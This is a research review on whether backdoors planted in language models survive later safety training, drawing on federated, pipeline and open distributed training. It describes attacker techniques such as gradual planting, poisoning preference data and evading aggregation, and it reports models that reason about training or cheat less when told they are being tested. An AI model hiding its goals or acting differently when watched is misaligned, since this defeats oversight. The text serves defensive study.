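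An active goal could become stronger, because each reward for good behaviour would also reinforce the reasoning behind it. It could also disappear, because wanting to behave well produces the same behaviour in fewer steps. Hubinger thought the sleeper agents were evidence on this question, because the deceptive reasoning faded in small models and persisted in large ones. The Llama results make that evidence less convincing, because distilled reasoning weakened the backdoor even in a model with 70 billion parameters.

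The model's goal might also change while the deception persists. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog points out that once a model consistently fakes good behaviour, training acts on its goal only through whether that goal motivates faking. Random changes could then replace the goal with another that motivates faking equally well. Another commenter there dismisses the sleeper-agent results as ordinary backdoor research. That is hardly a criticism for a group that fine-tunes a model together, because its main concern is a planted backdoor.

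The replications also weaken the claim that safety training leaves planted backdoors in place. Some backdoors disappeared under ordinary safety SFT, and a change of style suppressed most of the others. Safety training still sometimes fails, and it can appear to have worked when it hasn't. Developers therefore have reason to be cautious about relying on it, but these results don't provide an estimate of how often an acquired goal would survive.

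### Reasoning about training that nobody planted

In October 2026, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported a case that bears on whether models can learn to hide their goals. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) reviewed transcripts from standard tests of the language model GLM-5.3. The model occasionally considered that developers might train on its outputs, and factored this into its decisions. For example, it reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. Nobody had prompted this, and the test environments mentioned neither training nor future models.

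Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. A model would need it to protect a bad goal from training, and Hubinger and colleagues had to supply such reasoning through examples. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that GLM-5.3 developed it through reinforcement learning, by extending its reasoning about how to earn reward and whether a situation is a test.

Other models have shown similar reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, warn that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment tests. By the end of one period of reinforcement learning for general abilities, OpenAI found such reasoning so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model believed it was in training.

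The GLM-5.3 finding makes it more plausible that a model could learn to hide a goal without anyone planting the idea. However, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. The transcripts came from tests, not training, so they don't show that the reasoning ever changed the effect of a training update. Højmark and Newman did not try to train the reasoning away, so their work doesn't show whether it would survive further training. They argue that researchers need to look for such reasoning during training as well as in the finished model.

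Conditional misbehaviour can also appear without a planted trigger. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 a task on which it often cheated. It cheated in 34% of attempts normally, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single task. They also don't show whether Fable 5.2 was deliberately hiding anything, since it may just have learned that cheating is less acceptable in a test. Measuring both rates again after further safety training would show whether the difference persists.

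## Safety training after a participant has planted a backdoor

After joint fine-tuning, the group or the next owner can give the model safety training. Only a few experiments show how this affects an existing backdoor, and their results differ widely. Ersoy and colleagues found that a participant's backdoor still worked on more than 60% of triggered prompts after safety training. Other researchers, who poisoned a single developer's data, found that clean preference training brought the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero. In both studies the backdoor made the model answer harmful requests, so the safety examples trained the model directly against the planted behaviour.

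### A backdoor in one stage of a pipeline

Ersoy and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on conversations about finance. They split the model into four equal stages, and the attacker held the second. No text reaches that stage, so the attacker couldn't add poisoned examples. It prepared the backdoor in advance on its own copy of the public model that the group started from. It trained only the layers it would hold, to make the model answer harmful requests when the trigger was present and decline them otherwise. During the joint fine-tuning, it added the resulting weight change to its stage in small portions. The model learned the finance task almost as well as without the attack, so the other participants had no reason to be suspicious.

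The finished model answered 94% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Ersoy and colleagues then trained it on safe responses to harmful requests without the trigger, and it still answered more than 60% of those with the trigger. The clean model's rate before safety training was about 20%. Even if safety training had not lowered that rate, answering 60% would mean that the trigger overrode about half of the refusals a clean model would have given.

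The safety training was mild. It ran for as many steps as the attacker's preparation but at a tenth of the learning rate, so it could move each weight only about a tenth as far. A higher learning rate or more steps might have removed more of the backdoor, but perhaps also weakened the model's other abilities.

The safety examples also came from the dataset the attacker had used, which could have affected the result in either direction. Dai and Li found that examples resembling the poisoned ones do the most to overwrite a backdoor, and these were about as close a match as a defender who doesn't know the trigger could find. But the attacker had already trained its stage to give safe responses when the trigger was absent. If the model still gave them after the finance training, the safety examples had little left to correct, and their gradients were small.

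The experiment used one small model and one safety procedure, and the attacker always held the same stage. Ersoy and colleagues leave LoRA training and possible defences to future work. *SENTINEL* describes a way to check each stage's work in this kind of training, but its tests used attacks that interrupt training. An attack that leaves ordinary performance intact may be harder to catch.

### Gradual and sudden planting

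The same safety training erased the backdoor when the attacker added the whole weight change at the start of the joint fine-tuning. Ersoy and colleagues conclude that adding the change gradually makes the backdoor more robust. The surveillance experiment of Kaur and colleagues is consistent with this, since the backdoor faded more slowly after occasional poisoning than after continuous poisoning.

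However, the gradual version also finished later, so the finance training had less time to wear it down. If ordinary training shrinks a planted shift by 0.2% at every step, a shift made entirely at the start is down to 14% of its original size after 1,000 steps. If the attacker makes half of the shift at the start and half midway, 25% remains. Finishing later could therefore be enough on its own for a backdoor to survive safety training. To rule this out, the researchers would have to add the whole shift at once when the gradual version finished.

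Gradual planting may itself also help the backdoor survive. A large, sudden change disturbs the numbers that one stage passes to the next, so finance training would tend strongly to reverse it, while small changes would give the other stages time to adjust. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of gradual planting from that of timing. Ersoy and colleagues tried several portion sizes and frequencies but put only the best-performing combination through safety training, so it is unknown whether survival increases steadily as planting becomes more gradual.

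If backdoors survive safety training because they were planted late, the people running distributed fine-tuning need to check the last part of a run most closely. If backdoors survive because they were planted gradually, small changes at any point in the run are a concern, and those are harder to notice.

### Clean preference training after poisoned examples

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied a developer who collects data for each training stage from different outside sources. The training was not distributed, but it followed a similar order, with poisoned supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by safety training. They tested Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B. Poisoning 2% of the examples that teach refusal was enough to achieve an attack success rate (ASR) above 90%.

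The developer then trained the model on public preference data about harmlessness, using direct preference optimisation (DPO) in some runs and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in others. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which a second model, trained on the same preferences, scores the responses. When the preference data were clean, both methods brought the ASR close to zero in all four models. The researchers tested 250 triggered prompts. They also scored the responses with a clean reward model, which can detect responses that are slightly worse without being outright harmful. After clean training, the scores with and without the trigger were about the same.

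In the PPO runs, the developer trained only a LoRA adapter. Luong and Chen found that adapter training on clean classification tasks left an attack success rate of at least 84%. The difference suggests that an adapter can overcome a backdoor in the frozen weights when its training data oppose the planted behaviour, although Sanderson and colleagues also used adapters of unusually high rank.

Several differences could explain why Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor disappeared and the one in the pipeline didn't. They planted theirs with fewer than 100 poisoned examples in the main runs, and their DPO used ten times the learning rate of Ersoy and colleagues' safety training. How a backdoor is made probably matters too. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of safety SFT to backdoors from several sources. It reduced the ASR of an ordinary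 backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B from 95.2% to zero, but that of a publicly released sleeper agent, built on Mistral-7B, only from 93.2% to 92.0%. The comparison is loose because the models and test prompts differed. They designed their own attack to survive safety training, and it did until they trained for so long that the model's general ability fell sharply.

Ordinary fine-tuning of backdoored agents has equally mixed results, as *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports.

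### Whether the backdoor was still there

Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. Their evidence comes from runs in which some of the preference data were poisoned. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, poisoning 1% of the preference pairs gave an ASR of 100% if the SFT data had also contained a little poison. Without poison in the SFT data, poisoning 1.5% of the pairs gave 92.8%, and reaching 100% took 2%. Carrying an earlier backdoor through to the finished model therefore took less poisoned preference data than planting a new one.

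These runs don't show a backdoor coming back. The developer started with a model whose backdoor still worked, then trained it on clean and poisoned preference pairs mixed in one DPO run. The poisoned pairs may have kept the backdoor working despite the clean pairs. To show that a backdoor was only deactivated, researchers have to deactivate it and then revive it.

One of their experiments comes close to this. They trained Llama on poisoned SFT data, then on clean preference data with DPO, and finally with PPO and a poisoned reward model. The backdoor did not return. The same combination of poisoned SFT data and poisoned rewards had worked without the clean DPO stage. So the clean stage removed something the later attack needed, which is evidence against their interpretation.

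It is weak evidence, though, because reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model produces. If a model gives the planted response to one triggered prompt in 10,000, and training includes 5,000 triggered prompts, there is a 61% chance that the response never appears and so is never reinforced. The weights could still contain much of what the model had learned. This limitation would also explain why poisoned rewards achieved almost nothing without poisoned SFT data. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, they achieved nothing even with that data. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain capacity for this attack to work, but they tested only one model of that size.

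A more sensitive test would compare how fast two models learn the backdoor from the same few poisoned examples. One would have had the backdoor before its safety training, and the other would have had the same training without any poison. If the first learned faster, some trace of the backdoor must have survived.

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, made a similar comparison for defences that directly edit the weights of a backdoored adapter. The edited adapters had an attack success rate of zero. After one training pass over five poisoned examples, most were back above 90%, while a base model that had never had the backdoor was still at zero. After a second pass, the base model had also reached 100%. The edited adapters therefore kept a trace of the backdoor, but it saved the attacker only one pass. The models were small, and some tests used only 12 prompts.

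The choice of comparison model also matters. In the same experiments, an adapter trained on harmless data resisted the poison better than the base model did, reaching only 42% after two passes. Safety training might make a model harder to poison in the same way. A safety-trained model could then contain a trace of the backdoor and still learn it no faster than a raw base model, because the added resistance would offset the trace's effect.

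He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested whether a planted behaviour returns after ordinary training has suppressed it. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Hints then misled it on 70.3% of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly. Supervised fine-tuning on good answers reduced this to 5.9%. The rate was 11.1% after further training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, and 35.5% after training on 2,000 examples of cheating.

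The first increase, from 5.9% to 11.1%, supports the idea that the behaviour was suppressed, because the later data contained no cheating. But the increase is only about six questions, and the rate hardly changed in a smaller Qwen model. The increase to 35.5% is less alarming given that the original model already followed such hints 26.1% of the time. Training on 2,000 examples had raised that rate to 70.3%. A similar number of bad examples had much less effect after suppression, so the behaviour seems to have become harder to teach, unless differences in the training settings explain the gap.

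He et al. also had an advantage that the owner of a backdoored model lacks, because their corrective examples contained the hints, which correspond to the trigger. Their best method trains the model to recover from the middle of a bad response. This requires a supply of bad responses, which an owner can't collect without being able to set off the backdoor.

Together, these experiments make it plausible that safety training sometimes leaves a dormant backdoor, but Sanderson and colleagues have not shown that this happened in their models. The pirate-trained Llama sleeper agents are better evidence because their backdoor returned on clean data.

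Sanderson and colleagues also tested two attackers with different triggers, one poisoning the SFT data and the other the DPO data. The later trigger had a much larger effect, but the earlier one still made Llama's responses slightly worse. Competing backdoors in the federated simulations' image classifiers had mostly overwritten one another. A second attacker may therefore not remove the first one's backdoor, although the remaining effect here was small.

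### Repairing harm that needs no trigger

Some participants may want to weaken a model's safety on all inputs. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) simulated ten participants who trained LoRA adapters for Llama2-7B over 100 rounds. Three of them trained on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, with no trigger, so this attack is not a backdoor. On one pair of datasets, an automated judge rated 66% of the model's responses to harmful requests as safe without the attack and 26% with it. None of the six robust aggregation methods tested raised this share above 28%.

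After the last round, the server repaired the model by fine-tuning the merged adapter on 1,000 examples, some of them ordinary requests with helpful answers and the rest harmful requests with safe answers. The share of safe responses rose to 84% when another language model had written the examples, to 73% when the attacked model wrote its own, and to 44% when the server took them from an existing dataset. The best repair left the model safer than it would have been without an attack. It also improved a model that nobody had attacked, so part of the gain came from extra safety training rather than from undoing the attack.

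This result is useful to operators who worry about visible harm, but it is little evidence about backdoors, because the repair worked on requests that the damaged model was visibly getting wrong. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model either declines a harmful request or answers it. SFT then pushes the model towards declining in proportion to the probability that it would answer. A backdoored model might answer only 1% of harmful requests without the trigger, so the same examples would push a model that answers 74% of them 74 times as strongly. The repair data would therefore correct almost nothing in the backdoored model, even if it answered every triggered request.

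The safety score can also miss a backdoor. Ye and colleagues measured it on prompts without a trigger, where a backdoored model can look safe both before and after the repair. Tao and colleagues, who repeated the attack on newer models, also measured safety without a trigger. An attacker could combine a general attack on safety with a backdoor. The server would detect the general loss of safety, repair it and get a good score without testing the backdoor.

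The repair might still work against a backdoor. Clean preference training did remove the one planted by Sanderson and colleagues, whose model also behaved well without the trigger. Ye and colleagues' server retrained the same adapter that the attackers had changed, which should be easier than correcting frozen weights with a new adapter. Adding triggered prompts to their experiment would test this with little extra work.

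### Federated durability and sleeper agents compared

The pipeline experiment combines features of two kinds of research that have mostly developed separately. The table sets it beside them.

| | Federated durability experiments | Sleeper-agent experiments | Ersoy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who plants the backdoor | One or a few of many participants | Researchers who train the whole model | One participant with a quarter of the layers |
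| Amount of poisoned training | A minority of updates, often for 30 to 200 rounds | At least 100,000 examples in the Llama replication | A preparatory run on the attacker's own stage |
| Do later data resemble triggered inputs? | Often, because honest participants train on the same task | Sometimes, as with programming prompts set in 2023 | Yes, they are harmful requests from the same dataset |
| Does later training aim to remove bad behaviour? | No | Yes | Yes |
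| What researchers measure | Rounds until the ASR falls below a threshold | How often the planted behaviour appears after safety training | ASR after safety training |

Dai and Li's finding about resemblance seems to carry over from federated learning to safety training. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar explanation for language models. If the model's inner layers still represent a triggered request much like an ordinary harmful one, safety training on ordinary requests also changes the response to the triggered request.

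This implies that the effect of safety training should depend on the backdoor. Safety training might even strengthen a backdoor that makes the model refuse requests, which is the kind that Biswas and colleagues and several others used in their experiments on joint fine-tuning. The near-zero rates that Sanderson and colleagues found therefore don't indicate how such a backdoor would respond.

More poisoned training also tends to produce a more durable backdoor in both settings. A participant whose updates the server averages with others usually has less influence than researchers who train the whole model for as long as they like, so the sleeper-agent results may overstate how well the participant's backdoor would survive. This reasoning doesn't apply to attackers who stay for hundreds of rounds, or to pipeline training, where the attacker's stage isn't averaged with honest copies.

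A backdoor's lifespan can't be used to predict how it will respond to safety training. One that lasts 500 rounds of training that didn't counteract it might disappear quickly under training that does, while one that fades within 20 rounds might survive safety training that barely changes the weights. Safety training also doesn't always weaken a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues point out that in one configuration of the original sleeper-agent experiment, the code the model wrote when triggered became slightly more vulnerable after reinforcement learning, perhaps by chance or because the model had become more capable.

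The sleeper-agent findings about deceptive reasoning matter less to a group that trains a model together, because a participant can plant a lasting backdoor without such reasoning. The warning about adversarial training still applies if the group searches for the trigger.

Sleeper-agent researchers also stop planting the backdoor before safety training begins, but an attacker in a joint project may continue. If the same participants supply the preference data, they can poison that too. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, poisoning 1% of the preference pairs was enough for a backdoor to survive this stage. A group that relies on safety training would do better to have one trusted party run it on data that the other participants did not supply, as the server did in Ye and colleagues' work.

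## What is known from deployed systems

The evidence on persistence comes from backdoors that researchers planted themselves, mostly in small experiments. Operators of deployed systems rarely publish comparable evidence, but they describe how many devices take part, how often and under what limits. Judging by these figures, attackers in the experiments seem to have had far more influence than they would have over a phone keyboard's model, but about as much as they would have in an open training run for a large language model.

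### Phone keyboards

Google's Gboard keyboard predicts words with small models that learn from what people type. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty of these models, each for one language and region. Each phone clips its update before sending it, and the server adds noise to the combined result, so that the finished model reveals little about any one person. Clipping and noise also limit what one phone can do to the model, although an attacker who rewrites the phone's software might skip the clipping.

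The table compares Gboard with the main Neurotoxin test. The 2026 column describes an English model trained on a newer system.

| | Neurotoxin simulation | Gboard, 2023 | Gboard, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 8,000 | 0.8–16.6 million | 11.8 million |
| Participants per round | 10 | At least 6,500 | 6,500 |
| Rounds of training | Over 2,000 | 430–3,600 | 5,000 |
| Rounds one participant can join | 40 or more in a row (the attacker) | 2–8 in total | 3 in total |
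| Clipping and noise | Clipping, with noise in one test | Both | Both |

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued that research on poisoning had assumed implausibly strong attackers. Earlier studies let the attacker control 20% to 50% of participants, but a quarter of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would be 250 million phones. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and break into their software, or rent a network of hacked ones, but would then have to keep up with every change to the app. Bank fraud or ransomware would be a simpler way to profit from the same phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic limit at about 0.1% of phones for an attacker who only poisons the data on them, and 0.01% for one who rewrites the model updates the phones send. Two of the four authors worked at Google, so they knew production systems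 well but also had an interest in the answer.

Their experiments tested attacks that lower a model's accuracy on all inputs, not backdoors. Even when the attacker controlled 1% of participants, simple defences such as clipping usually kept the loss of accuracy below 1%. This is only weak evidence about backdoors, because an attack on overall accuracy has to outweigh honest updates that improve the same task, while a backdoor can rely on inputs that rarely appear in honest participants' data.

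An attacker with 0.1% of the phones would supply an estimated six or seven of the 6,500 updates in an average Gboard round. The Neurotoxin attacker supplied a tenth of the updates in each attacked round, a share about a hundred times as large. If honest training undoes a fixed fraction of the planted shift per round, the shift levels off in proportion to the attacker's share. The Gboard attacker would then achieve about a hundredth of the Neurotoxin attacker's shift, and would match it only if honest training undid the Gboard backdoor about a hundred times more slowly.

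A backdoor can be forgotten very slowly if its trigger is a rare word, as in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor. The dimensions given by Xu and colleagues imply that word embeddings make up roughly 80% to 90% of the weights in these models too. The noise changes the embeddings of rare words, which honest training does not. In any one direction, the noise is typically at least seven times as large as the largest update one phone can contribute after clipping. But Google's method adds the noise to the running total of all updates, so it doesn't build up from round to round as an attacker's repeated updates do. The noise should therefore hinder a brief attack more than a prolonged one.

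An attacker needs fewer hacked phones to backdoor a model for a small region. 0.1% of the estimated population is 16,600 phones for the Brazilian Portuguese model and 830 for the European Portuguese one.

### Training on uploaded data

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer system, which Google now uses to train Gboard models. Phones now upload encrypted training data once instead of computing updates, and the server trains the model inside trusted execution environments. This protected hardware hides the data from the operator and can prove which program is running.

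An attacker can still upload poisoned text but can no longer send a hand-made update, so they cannot scale an update up or confine it to weights that honest participants rarely change. However, Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that poisoning data can reach more phones than sending hand-made updates can.

The change also affects how much persistence matters. Under the old system, an English model trained for 8,616 rounds over 85 days, or about 100 rounds a day. Some simulated backdoors lasted more than 900 rounds, which would have been about nine days at that rate. A backdoor planted shortly before training ended would have needed to last only hours. In the new system, the server collects all the data before training and spreads each phone's contributions evenly over the run, so poisoned uploads would keep recurring until training ended. The attack would then depend mainly on whether there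 was enough poisoned data to plant the backdoor at all.

The even schedule also removes an advantage for attackers. Under the old system, phones that were often available, or available at unpopular times, were more likely to contribute, so an attacker who left phones plugged in and online all day could have gained more than a proportional share of the updates. In one 38-day run for Japanese, only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones contributed. The new system used all 17.8 million uploads it had collected, without this bias.

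Google's operators can't read the uploads, so they can't inspect them for poison. A filter could run inside the protected hardware, where outsiders could verify its code. Daly and colleagues do not discuss poisoning of their system, but they mention that Intel's OpenFL also puts protected hardware on the participants' side, so the server can check which code produced an update. That would stop a participant from altering the training program, but not from feeding it poisoned data.

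### Groups of organisations and open runs

Keyboard models have only a few million weights, and the new system has so far trained models of up to 10 million. Organisations may instead fine-tune a much larger language model together. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe such groups as having up to 100 members, all of whom take part in every round. In a group of twenty, each member supplies 5% of the updates, close to the simulated shares. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider a malicious member unlikely, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. They also found poisoned data completely ineffective in such groups, but this finding again covers only attacks on overall accuracy. In the later experiment by Zhao and colleagues, poisoned examples scattered across honest participants planted a backdoor very reliably.

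Contracts offer no protection when anyone can join. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes a live run that trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters without registering or approving its contributors. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used the same system, called Gauntlet, to train a model of 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant needed at least eight data-centre graphics processors, which made joining expensive, but an attacker could have joined without permission and without hacking anyone's phone. At least 70 participants contributed in total, with an average of 17 per round, so a single participant supplied about 6% of a typical round.

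Gauntlet pays contributors for useful work. A validator applies some of the submitted updates to the model and checks whether they reduce its loss on small batches of data. It also gives a negative score to participants whose updates help more on random data than on their assigned data, which suggests they copied someone else's work. Before averaging, the system scales the updates relative to their median length so that no single participant can dominate a round.

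These checks can catch idleness, copying and crude sabotage. They are less suited to catching backdoors, because an update can improve the model on ordinary data while planting a hidden behaviour. The scaling works like norm clipping, so it doesn't stop a participant who returns many times.

The way participants compressed their updates might even help a backdoor last. To save bandwidth, each participant sent only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096 weights. It kept the rest in a buffer that shrank by 5% per round and added them to its next update. A small, steady change of size $x$ can therefore build up to at most

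$$x\,(1+0.95+0.95^2+\cdots)=20x$$

If $20x$ is still too small to be among the 64 largest, the participant never sends it. Honest training then doesn't change that weight, although it would have changed it slowly without compression. A backdoor in such weights could last longer than the simulations suggest. Nobody seems to have tested this, and which weights honest participants neglect may change during a long run.

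After pretraining, the organisers fine-tuned the model themselves on about 14.8 billion tokens of conversations and other material. In experiments on inherited models, this kind of clean training weakened many backdoors but did not reliably remove them. Lidin and colleagues report only standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, which a backdoored model can pass. But they have released the finished models and checkpoints from pretraining, so outsiders could search for a suspicious behaviour and trace when it appeared and whether it faded.

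For the Agora run of 2026, Avraham and colleagues describe an "Authorizer" that verifies a newcomer's software package before admission, then assigns the newcomer to whichever stage of the model needs more computing power. An attacker would therefore have less choice over which layers to hold. The run recorded 669 arrivals and 607 departures in 40 days, so a participant who planted a backdoor and left would not have stood out. For training split into stages like this, *SENTINEL* reports F1 scores above 90% at detecting malicious participants (the F1 score combines the share of attackers caught with the share of accusations that are correct), but its tests did not involve backdoors.

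### Searching finished models for backdoors

Many developers build on models whose earlier training they never saw. Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 as the base for Composer 2 is an ordinary commercial example. A developer in this position can only examine the model itself.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner for this purpose at Microsoft. It needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them:

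1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. These often contain pieces of the poisoned examples.
2. It looks for strings that recur in the outputs.
3. It puts fragments of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and measures the model's reaction. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and unlike the normal answer, while the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger.
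4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour sharply.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed reply and five of six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is a good result for a method that assumes so little, but 13 models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, and the true rate could be as high as about 21%. Even a 1% rate would be a problem when scanning a large public collection. At that rate, if one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, the scanner would flag about eleven clean models for every backdoored one it caught.

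The test conditions also favoured memorisation. Half of the examples used to plant each backdoor contained the trigger, and the researchers trained each model directly on those examples. In joint training, the shared model receives only a diluted update from the attacker. A later owner may also have trained the model on clean data, which could erase the memorised examples before it erases the backdoor. The scanner's performance on backdoors that survive such training is unknown.

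Later training may leave a backdoor both weaker and harder for the scanner to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need to recover the whole phrase. Clean training could remove this advantage, because Souly and colleagues found that it made their backdoor respond more precisely to the real trigger. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence and warns that it may miss some kinds of backdoor.

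The US government's TrojAI programme worked on detection for much longer. It began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, and covered image classifiers, language models and game-playing agents. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes two main approaches. Analysing the weights for statistical anomalies is fast, but works less well as models grow. Reconstructing the trigger works better but takes much more computation. The report concludes that the number of possible text inputs makes traditional detection infeasible for today's large language models, and that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely and be sure it is gone.

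Microsoft's results don't really contradict this. The scanner avoids searching through every possible phrase by taking its candidates from text the model has memorised. If the model hasn't memorised the trigger, the defender has to do the full search.

In one TrojAI experiment, evaluators tested detectors developed for backdoors with a high attack success rate (ASR) on weaker backdoors. On question-answering models, most detectors lost little accuracy. On larger language models, the four best detectors separated backdoored from clean models perfectly when the ASR was above 95%. On a set of 12 models with weaker backdoors, their performance varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. These backdoors were weak from the start, and a backdoor that has faded may leave different traces. Still, the result suggests that partial removal could make a backdoor harder to detect while it still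 works some of the time.

Clean models can also behave as if they had a backdoor. An image classifier may learn to associate cows with grass, for example, and then respond to grass much as a backdoored model responds to its trigger. Reese and colleagues call such cases "natural trojans" and found that they often caused false alarms in detectors. An unexplained reaction to a phrase therefore doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor.

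### The lack of confirmed cases

The papers on Gboard and Covenant-72B, and Microsoft's work on its scanner, report no confirmed case of a minority of participants planting a backdoor in a deployed, jointly trained model. This is only weak evidence that no such backdoor exists, because a case would become public only if someone triggered the backdoor, recognised the result as more than an ordinary error, traced it to a participant and published the finding. Secure aggregation makes the tracing especially difficult.

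Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor, and that a backdoor would have a 5% chance of becoming public. Hearing of none should lower their estimate only to about 9.5%. If a backdoor had a 90% chance of becoming public, hearing of none should lower it to about 1%.

Two facts also suggest that such attacks really are rare. A keyboard model can do little for an attacker beyond suggesting a word, and few people could join the training of a large language model before these open runs. Both apply less to a jointly trained model that can run commands or handle private data.

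Operators could learn more by testing their own systems. Xu and colleagues mention that earlier work at Google audited production language models for memorised user data. To audit for backdoors in a similar way, an operator could have a few participants it controls plant a harmless behaviour in a copy of a real run, withdraw those participants, and measure the attack success rate until training ended. This would show how long the backdoor lasts under real clipping, noise and participation.
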